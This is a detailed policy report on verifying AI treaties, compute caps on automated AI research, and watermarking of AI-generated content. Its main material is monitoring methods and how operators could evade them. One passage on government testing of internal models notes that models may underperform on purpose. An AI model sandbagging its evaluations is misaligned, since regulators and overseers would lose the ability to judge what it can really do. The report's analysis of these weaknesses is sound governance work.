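A single alarm also gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. At 95% confidence, the rate is between one alarm in about 350 hours and one in about 1.6 hours, or between about 290 and 63,000 alarms an hour for 100,000 chips. Kimpson's result is promising evidence that the signal exists, but showing whether inspectors could cope with the errors would require many more hours of recordings on many more chips.

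Inspectors would probably look for large groups of chips that raise the alarm together instead of investigating each alarm separately, because a run large enough to break the treaty would use thousands of chips at once. This would work well if false alarms were independent, but an operator that introduced a new, permitted kind of job could set off thousands of sensors at the same time.

The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and then miss hidden training, without raising alarms on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

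Kimpson's rule is also simpler than Daley's treaty, which permits training runs below the threshold. Detecting that a chip is training would not show whether the run is small and lawful or part of a much larger one. The two countries could avoid this problem by declaring some clusters inference-only and using these sensors there, and applying stricter checks to a smaller number of training sites.

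### Repeating part of the work

The inspectors would need to check what each run at the training sites involved. A developer can produce a training transcript by saving snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals and recording which data it used between them. An inspector can later start from one snapshot, repeat the training steps that followed and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

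*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a version for an auditor who suspects the trainer. The auditor repeats the training and stores the weights in a Merkle tree, a structure of short digital fingerprints that lets two parties compare very large records quickly. If the final results differ, the auditor and trainer compare the fingerprints from halfway through to see which half contains the step where the runs diverged. They keep halving the remaining range until they find that step, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of one million steps.

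Repeating an entire 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would probably have to repeat only selected parts. They would also need the data and the weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit, whose proposal Ansari reviews, suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Existing schemes of this kind are not provably secure, and nobody has a production system that works for the largest training runs at an acceptable cost.

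The same idea works for other computing. The operator keeps a log of every job, and inspectors choose some at random and run them again. But two runs of the same job may produce slightly different outputs even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that addresses this problem for inference.

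Random checks are effective because a treaty violation would have to be large. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about a third of that. If inspectors could pick random pieces of the cluster's total chip time and tell whether the declaration for each was true, eight checks would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. If the operator divided the run equally among ten such clusters, inspectors would need about 91 checks in all for the same chance.

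This calculation assumes that the log accounts for all of the chip time. Otherwise, an operator could leave out the secret run, and every job in the log would pass. Inspectors would need independent evidence that the log is complete, such as records of network traffic or a sensor like Kimpson's. Another proposal, by Mauricio Baker of RAND, is to test a chip's memory. If the test shows that the memory has been erased or filled with data the inspectors chose, the chip cannot be holding a hidden model at that moment. This might work without replacing the hardware in existing data centres.

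### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, and anyone can check it mathematically. Inspectors could use one to confirm that a particular model produced a particular reply, without seeing the model or repeating the work. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such methods as often adding substantial computation for the party that makes the proof or the one that checks it.

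Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that reduces this overhead, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that a reply came from those weights. Anthropic mentions uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with AI pacing requirements, which would include a treaty like Daley's.

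The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a published model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), making a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

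An overhead of 70 to 95 times rules out proving that every reply came from the declared model, but inspectors can again check a random sample. If 1% of a provider's replies did not come from that model, 300 checks would catch at least one of them with 95% probability, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

Proving 300 replies would take about as much GPU time as producing 22,000 to 28,000 ordinary ones, which is less than 0.03% of the daily work of a provider that handles 100 million requests a day. Finding rare cheating would take much more GPU time. If only one reply in a million were false, the inspectors would need about three million proofs, which would use more GPU time than the provider's entire service does in two days.

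Sampling works only if the provider commits to all its replies before it learns which ones the inspectors have chosen. Otherwise, it could prepare honest answers only for those. Like repeated computation, the proofs cover only the jobs in the log, so a provider could prove all its replies honestly while other chips in the same building trained a secret model.

The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and build a slow reference version of the checking software. But the technical paper, the Lean version and the code people run might not match exactly, and Anthropic does not promise that they do. This further weakness matters more for a treaty than for a consumer product, and both governments would want their own experts to compare the three. FlashProve's proofs also cover only inference, not training. At the May workshop, research groups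 discussed extending such proofs to the amount of computation used in training.

### Access that reassures and exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states rarely agree on arms control. A government needs to see enough of its rival's activity to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited activities happen in the same facility. In work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman contrasts missile silos, which satellites can see, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

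Data centres are large and visible, but one cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who checks chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make this problem worse, even if it lets inspectors learn more from less access. An AI system that detects a prohibited run from power readings could also use those readings to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. It could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. The other government may also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger systems, so the country under inspection has to consider future methods too.

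A country that fears spying may restrict the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in other countries can use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A more sensitive monitor could therefore reduce the chance of an agreement.

This risk has not materialised in AI negotiations, and it depends on what each sensor reveals. A monitor that detects more violations while revealing little else should make agreement easier. According to the workshop summary, the coarse readings from power sensors can be an advantage because they disclose fewer commercial secrets. A very precise current sensor might lose that advantage, and researchers have begun to study how to classify a chip's work without leaking other information.

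Engineers can also design a system to reveal only whether the operator has complied. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this:

1. The operator records its work and keeps the records on its own premises.
2. It gives the inspectors signed hashes, which are fingerprints of the records. They reveal nothing useful but prevent the operator from changing the records later.
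3. The inspectors choose a random sample.
4. The operator puts the chosen records into a secure environment, which checks them and gives the inspectors an answer in a format that both sides have agreed on in advance.

Devices on the network cables help show that the records match the real traffic. Both sides need to trust only some simple analogue components, which they can both examine. The rest of the system relies on repeating computations and comparing the results, and zero-knowledge proofs could replace much of that repetition once they take little enough computation to produce.

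Daley also favours separating the answer about compliance from any other information the system collects, a property Daley calls "filterability". The country under inspection should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six narrow verification tasks, but that this would work for a whole treaty against a state adversary is still conjecture. No such system can stop an intelligence agency from combining a "yes" or "no" with what it already knows.

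This seems a good answer to the most avoidable part of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a system that reveals one agreed fact about a sample is far less intrusive than an inspector with a laptop in the machine room. The two governments would still have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. Cryptography can quantify some of that risk, but it can't ensure that the US Senate or the Chinese leadership will accept it.

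### Inspectors and shutdowns alone

With the tools available in late 2026, the two countries could agree to declare their large data centres, exchange chip inventories and accept surprise visits. They could allow inspections of undeclared sites on suspicion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They could also monitor chip factories. According to Ansari, satellite images and electricity data can show whether an existing factory has shut down, and the technology for monitoring the construction of new ones is mature.

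A shutdown is easier to verify than a limit on what chips compute. A cluster that normally draws 23 megawatts uses far less power when it is off, and inspectors can seal the equipment and return to check the seals. A treaty that required some clusters to shut down completely would therefore need much less new technology than one that let them serve customers but not train large models. However, a shutdown would be much more expensive, because countries would also lose the use of those clusters for serving customers.

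A limit on electricity would be a compromise. A site limited to 5 megawatts for its chips could run about 7,000 H100s, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 410 days there instead of 90. Inspectors could check compliance with ordinary meters. But the limit would also restrict services for customers, and it would weaken as newer chips did more computation for the same power. A developer could also combine several sites if the treaty did not count them together.

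Such a treaty would need a fast response to suspected violations. Daley points out that if a prohibited run is found only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of it too late to prevent it. The host government can stop a run without any special hardware by cutting the electricity, and its rival can check from outside whether it does. Foreign inspectors could not force the government to do this, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a reactor by itself. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the consequences of a refusal, and Daley suggests more intensive inspections or the loss of market access.

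The two countries could also test better methods together before negotiating stricter limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification can affect which agreements become politically possible later. Joint tests on a few hundred chips would not require either country to open its most secret data centres. The tests could measure how often sensors like Kimpson's raise false alarms, what else the readings reveal, and how quickly inspectors notice a hidden training run.

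## Limits on automated AI research and the auditing of company computing

AI companies increasingly use their models to write research code, run experiments and prepare data for the next models. If AI systems did all of this work, each generation could build a better one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Enforcing limits on automated AI research would require someone to understand thousands of computing jobs, each smaller than the single very large job that inspectors under a training treaty would look for.

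In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, but people disagree about what that would involve. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows how it would work.

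### What the rules would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

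The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so officials would need evaluations to enforce the ban. A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict how companies develop AI. Casar called this narrower ban a priority for the next Congress (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans a similar bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026).

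The effect of such a ban depends on how much of the research AI has to do before the ban applies. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on Claude's share of its AI research and development, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). As of August, Claude did none of the measured kinds of work entirely on its own, so a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would have forbidden nothing at Anthropic. But Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, so a ban on using AI to help build better AI would have covered nearly all of it.

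Legislators could set a limit somewhere in between, but someone would then have to measure whether a company had exceeded it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff and models carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. A regulator would be unlikely to want to rely on the regulated company's own model for that judgement.

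A cap on research computing avoids this question because it applies whether people or AI systems do the research. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, expresses the cap as minimum shares for other uses. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving its models' capabilities. The paper also suggests an alternative rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

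### One experiment, three purposes

A compute threshold applies to an amount of computation, so regulators need to know a job's purpose only for a few inclusions and exclusions. Enforcing a cap on research requires knowing the purpose of every job, which the chips do not record.

Suppose a company trains a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, after filtering misleading text out of the data. By the formula used earlier, this takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 84 hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. The training run could be product work, if the company wants a cheap model for customer service. It could be safety research, if the company wants to find out whether the filter makes models more honest, or capability research, if it wants to know whether models learn faster from filtered data so that it can use the filter for its next flagship model.

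The code, data and electricity use could be identical in all three cases. The purpose can also change later. If the safety team finds that the filter makes models both more honest and quicker to learn, the flagship team will want it too. AI-written code raises the same problem, since a program that makes models run faster helps customers, safety monitoring and research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the AI Futures Project's most detailed proposal, counts a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the simplest and most robust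 definition would count everything an AI company does, but companies would then have no exempt computing for safety research or customers.

Erring towards overcounting makes sense if companies have a reason to relabel their work. But the honesty experiment would then count towards the cap, and a company close to its limit might cancel it.

### From a job log to a published total

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish compute allocation disclosures, which show how they divide their computing among uses, and wants outside auditors to verify them. Dean and Larsen's version starts with a log of every job, including its chip-hours, chip type and dates. For a research job, the company also records the owner, the code and data, and links to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether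 the company later trains on the result.

Companies already keep many of these records to control costs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) therefore rates tracking how companies distribute their computing as moderately to highly feasible, and identifies sorting that computing into categories as the main difficulty. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, AI classifiers and people share the sorting.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it spends 100,000 hours on H100s for research and 100,000 hours on a newer chip for customers. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes up 33% of the total. If it counts as 2.5, the share falls to 29%. The company could lower its reported share by several points by choosing a favourable ratio, so Dean and Larsen want it to publish the ratios. It also estimates how much computing capacity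 was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment not yet in use.

In one illustration, a company that is not pacing uses 64% of its computing for capability research and another 2% for customer requests that feed into training, for a capability total of 66%. Pacing reduces this total to 20% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%.

The auditor has to check that the logged jobs were what the company said they were, and that no computing is missing from the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats these as the two parts of verification. For the first, Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 projects that the company classified as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their computing. If 10% of the computing in this category was really capability research, the chance that the sample includes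 some of it is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The auditor would still have to recognise it, which is difficult with experiments like the one on filtered data.

As under a treaty, sampling cannot find computing that is missing from the log. For example, a company could pay another firm to run experiments or generate training data. Dean and Larsen worry especially about outside computing and misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. An auditor could compare the log with chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills. A government can order a domestic company to hand over these records, which is much easier than getting them from a rival state. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the computing that five large developers use, including rented chips. Such estimates could serve as a rough check on a company's total.

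Finally, the company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic shared a snapshot of its compute allocation and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing than frontier training, so the share does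 not measure overall effort. The figure is also self-reported and covers a single week, and a company under a cap could easily postpone experiments until the measured week was over.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

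### What a six-point error allows

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that auditors could still limit the error to about 6% by taking additional measures.

This is a forecast for a proposed system, and it can hold only if auditors get enough access, find nearly all the computing outside the log and agree on what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean, who posted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, said they had published it relatively quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

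Disagreement about definitions alone could use up most of the margin. In the example of a company that is pacing, 11% of computing goes to non-capability research. If a stricter auditor counted half of that as capability work, the capability total would rise from 20% to 25.5%, even though the company had hidden nothing.

Suppose that the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total computing, and that the law sets a cap of 20%. A company that reports 14% or less is compliant, because its true share is at most 20%. A company that reports more than 26% has broken the rule, because its true share is above 20% even if the error is as large as possible. A report between those figures proves neither. The same calculation works for the other caps that the AI Futures Project has discussed:

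| Cap | Shown to be compliant | Neither | Shown to be a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% or less | Above 14%, up to 26% | Above 26% |
| 15% | 9% or less | Above 9%, up to 21% | Above 21% |
| 10% | 4% or less | Above 4%, up to 16% | Above 16% |
| 5% | No report | 0% to 11% | Above 11% |

The August proposal would leave only 5% for capability research, so a company could report zero and still not prove that it had complied. Even with the 20% cap, few companies would report exceeding the limit, so most disputes would concern reports between 14% and 20%. A regulator could require companies to report no more than 14%, but an honest company would then lose almost a third of its allowance. It would be more sensible for the regulator to audit companies in this range more closely.

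A slowdown may still work even if audits of company computing are too inaccurate for a court. Larsen (2026) estimates in *Plan A* that a tenfold cut in research computing would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, reducing research from 66% to 20% of a company's computing would make progress about 2.5 times slower. A company that secretly used 26% would still progress about 2.1 times slower. It would gain an advantage over honest competitors, but most of the slowdown would remain.

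### Whether every plan needs disclosures

Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every plan to slow AI short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures. Any such plan restricts something, and a company can use unmonitored computing to evade the restriction. To enforce the rule about nine-month-old models, for example, auditors would have to check that no newer model was doing research anywhere in the company, and that the company wasn't using another company's newer model.

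This argument persuasively shows that auditors need to account for all the computing, but not that they always need to sort research by purpose. A temporary pause could require companies to use all their active computing for outside customers. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were genuine and that the results did not feed back into training, but they would not have to decide whether an experiment was safety or capability research. If any check on how companies use computing counts as a disclosure, Lifland's claim is probably right, but then it gives little support to the detailed scheme.

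Requiring publication is another way to deal with the boundary between safety and capability research. Under the August proposal, a company would publish the code and results of its required safety research, with limited exceptions. It would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since its competitors would benefit too. But it might also keep its newest methods out of that research, which would make the results less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% minimum and raising it if the arrangement works.

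A regulator would have to recognise safety research even if it took computing from customers instead of from research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which moving customers' computing to safety research early reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a minimum for safety research could achieve much of what a cap is meant to achieve. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

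A government could instead test companies' internal models regularly and tighten the limits if the models improved too fast. Testing requires no judgement about why a company ran a job, but it reveals a speed-up only after it has happened. Models may also underperform on purpose, and a company could keep its best model from the testers. The AI Futures Project recommends such tests for adjusting the caps, not as a replacement for them.

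Interviews could provide information that a log lacks, because researchers usually know why they ran an experiment. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews and protections, combined with harsh penalties, might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing. Interviews would become less useful as AI agents start more of the experiments, since fewer employees would know why they were run.

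Commercial secrecy affects all of these methods. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed. Competitors could tell when a large training run had begun even from bare totals every two weeks, and they would learn more from descriptions of 30 projects. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, so an auditor could see the details and publish only whether the company had complied.

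Audits of computing will miss most research that needs very little of it. Westover and Sheffield consider such research negligible, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Barnett estimated the computing used to develop 36 innovations in two leading language models, and concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the computing needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled every year, so caps may affect a growing share of research.

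A company also needs a lot of computing to turn an idea that took little computing to find into a frontier model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that covert projects can escape an audit while small but are difficult to scale up unnoticed. A cap would therefore probably slow the use of new ideas more than their discovery. Lifland warns that unused ideas can build up and cause a sudden burst of progress once companies are allowed to train large models again. Larsen reports a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that if the rules broke down, companies could quickly redirect the computing a cap had kept out of capability research.

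## Labelling AI-generated content and the detection of watermarks

The images, recordings and text that people make with AI products circulate in public, but a good synthetic photograph looks like a real one. Labelling laws therefore require AI companies to mark content when their systems create it, so that software can detect the mark later.

### The duties in force

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The providers' methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

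The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The wider EU postponement law gave systems already on the market a grace period until 2 December, which has just ended. Source code and very short outputs are exempt, as is standard editing such as spell-checking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

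*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can comply. The final Code, published in June, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show that their own methods are adequate. Signatories normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither meets all four requirements alone. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words).

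The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. Each provider must also offer a free tool that recognises the provider's own AI output. Legislators later postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026 and extended it to online platforms, websites that host AI models, and cameras.

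China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require hidden labels in a file's metadata and visible labels on content that might mislead people. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users what they find. If a file has no hidden label, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic when the uploader declares it AI-generated, and as suspected synthetic when the platform itself finds signs of AI.

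| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged |
| Visible labels | Professional users must label deepfakes and some text on public matters | Provider must offer users the option | Required on content that might mislead |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50(2) | Must look for and display standard provenance data from 2027 | Must check metadata and label content |

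### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. A provider can use it to record that its system made an image, and when. The software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the image and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a later change to the image or the record makes the check fail. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, believes only the C2PA standard meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

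The signature makes forgery difficult but does not prevent deletion. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and many websites remove metadata when they process uploads. From 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing standard provenance data where they can technically avoid it.

A watermark is part of the content. Watermarking software makes tiny changes to many pixels in an image, or adjusts the sound in a recording in ways that people are unlikely to hear. It spreads these changes widely so that a detector can still find the watermark after someone has cropped or compressed the file. Google's SynthID is one such system. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on these tools.

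### A watermark made of word choices

Text has no pixels to adjust, but a language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed hiding a signal in these choices. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software takes three steps:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
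2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest.
3. It slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, making the model more likely to choose one.

The division changes from token to token, so readers don't notice the same words appearing too often. A detector that has the key repeats the first two steps and counts the favoured tokens. It needs neither the model nor the user's question. If the text has T tokens, G of them are favoured, and a share γ would be favoured by chance, the number of standard deviations above expectation is

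z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ)).

If each word is one token and half of all words are favoured by chance, an unwatermarked 200-word text should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. A count of 130 is 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. Unwatermarked text would score this high about once in 75,000 times. At that threshold, a platform that checked ten million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 130 of them.

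Short texts give much weaker evidence. A 50-word text with 33 favoured words, almost the same share, scores only about 2.3 standard deviations above expectation, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least as high. Predictable text is also difficult to watermark. If a user asks for the exact wording of a law, the model has almost no choice of words in which to hide a signal.

Editing weakens the watermark. If someone rewrites the 200-word text so that half of the words carry no signal, the expected count falls from 130 to 115, which is only 2.1 standard deviations above chance. A text edited this heavily would need 800 words to reach 4.2 again.

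### How well watermarks survive

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar effect in a later paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people had heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A detector with that requirement can work on a long essay but not on most social media posts.

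A watermark need not make text noticeably worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested the text version of SynthID on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality in users' ratings.

Image watermarks can survive a lot of ordinary handling, but they have done badly against deliberate removal. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team in the 2024 competition removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little damage to the images. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that also worked on watermarks built into an image's overall structure, reducing the best detection rate for these to 43%.

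Attackers can also forge a watermark. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that someone who studied a watermarked model's output could imitate or remove its watermark for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. A forger could therefore make a human-written document look AI-generated. The one-in-75,000 error rate in the example covers only chance matches, not forgery, so a court should be wary of treating it as the probability that a person wrote a watermarked text.

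Engineers may not be able to fix these weaknesses by building better watermarks. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a strong watermark, meaning one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without seriously reducing the content's quality, is impossible under certain assumptions.

The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes with a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer. The attacker keeps the changes that preserve quality and discards the rest. Eventually the result depends so little on the original that a detector cannot flag it without also flagging a lot of unmarked content. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of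 how the watermark works.

The assumptions seem reasonable for an essay, because there are many ways to write a good one. They are less plausible when few good answers exist, though a provider then has little room to add a watermark. The proof also does not show that removal is easy or takes few resources, and most people who share a synthetic picture never try to remove the watermark. Watermarks can therefore still identify a lot of casual AI content, even if a determined propagandist can remove them.

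### Finding the mark

A provider can mark its output without giving the public a practical way to detect the mark. A California user who finds a suspicious video may have to try one company's tool after another, because each tool is only required to recognise its own company's output. Each additional tool also increases the chance of a false positive. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of real videos, and their errors are independent, about 2% of real videos will be flagged by at least one detector.

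The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Signatories could use a common system that sends each query to the right detector, mark content with a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or run a shared detector. A signpost seems best for limiting false alarms because users would not have to run every detector.

An attacker with access to a public detector can keep editing a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Providers can limit how many checks each user makes. For free-form text, Bontcheva and colleagues would let providers restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and regulators, because its results may be misleading. This may prevent false accusations, but ordinary readers then cannot check whether an article has a watermark.

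### Why an unmarked item may still be synthetic

Content without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because the mark may have been lost or removed, or the tool may never have added one. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, on their own computer and change the surrounding software. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Stable Signature* that users of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling a single line of code. They instead trained a watermark into the model, which makes it harder to remove, but someone with the weights can weaken the watermark by training the model further.

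European law places few obligations on such users. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and developers who publish only a model can choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission also says that someone who makes a deepfake for personal use and shares it on social media falls outside the Act. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, urged the drafters to strengthen the requirements for open-weight models.

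From 2027, California will prohibit hosting websites from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. This could make unmarked tools harder to find but will not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images on a website are synthetic. Providers that add marks made 200 of these, and 90% of the marks survive, so a detector finds 180. Of the 820 images without a detectable mark, 120 are synthetic, or about 15%. For an average image, a missing mark therefore halves the probability that it is synthetic, from 30% to about 15%. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a suspicious political video is authentic, because someone planning to deceive voters would probably choose a tool that adds no mark.

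Forensic detectors look for signs of AI in content that has no mark. The Code makes them optional because they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. Text detectors may face a more basic limit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived one from the total variation distance between human and machine text, a measure of how much their probabilities differ that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If this distance is V, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one is at most

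1/2 + V − V²/2.

If V is 0.2, even the best detector ranks the pair correctly only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that small differences add up over many samples, so detection remains possible unless the two kinds of text are identical. This helps more with an account that has posted a thousand times than with a single anonymous comment.

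Another approach is to mark authentic content. From 2028, California will require new cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed information about their origin by default, as far as this is technically feasible and consistent with established standards. A valid camera signature is better evidence that a news photograph is authentic than the absence of an AI mark. But someone could photograph a synthetic image on a screen and get a valid signature, and older cameras will keep producing real pictures without signatures for many years.

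### "Technically feasible" in court

One sentence of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI output, and the next requires the marking to work well as far as is "technically feasible". This qualification prevents the EU from punishing a company for failing to invent a watermark that nobody can remove, but it does not seem to excuse a company that adds no mark at all. A provider could argue that better protection against removal was impossible, but would find it much harder to argue that it could not mark images when its competitors do so every day.

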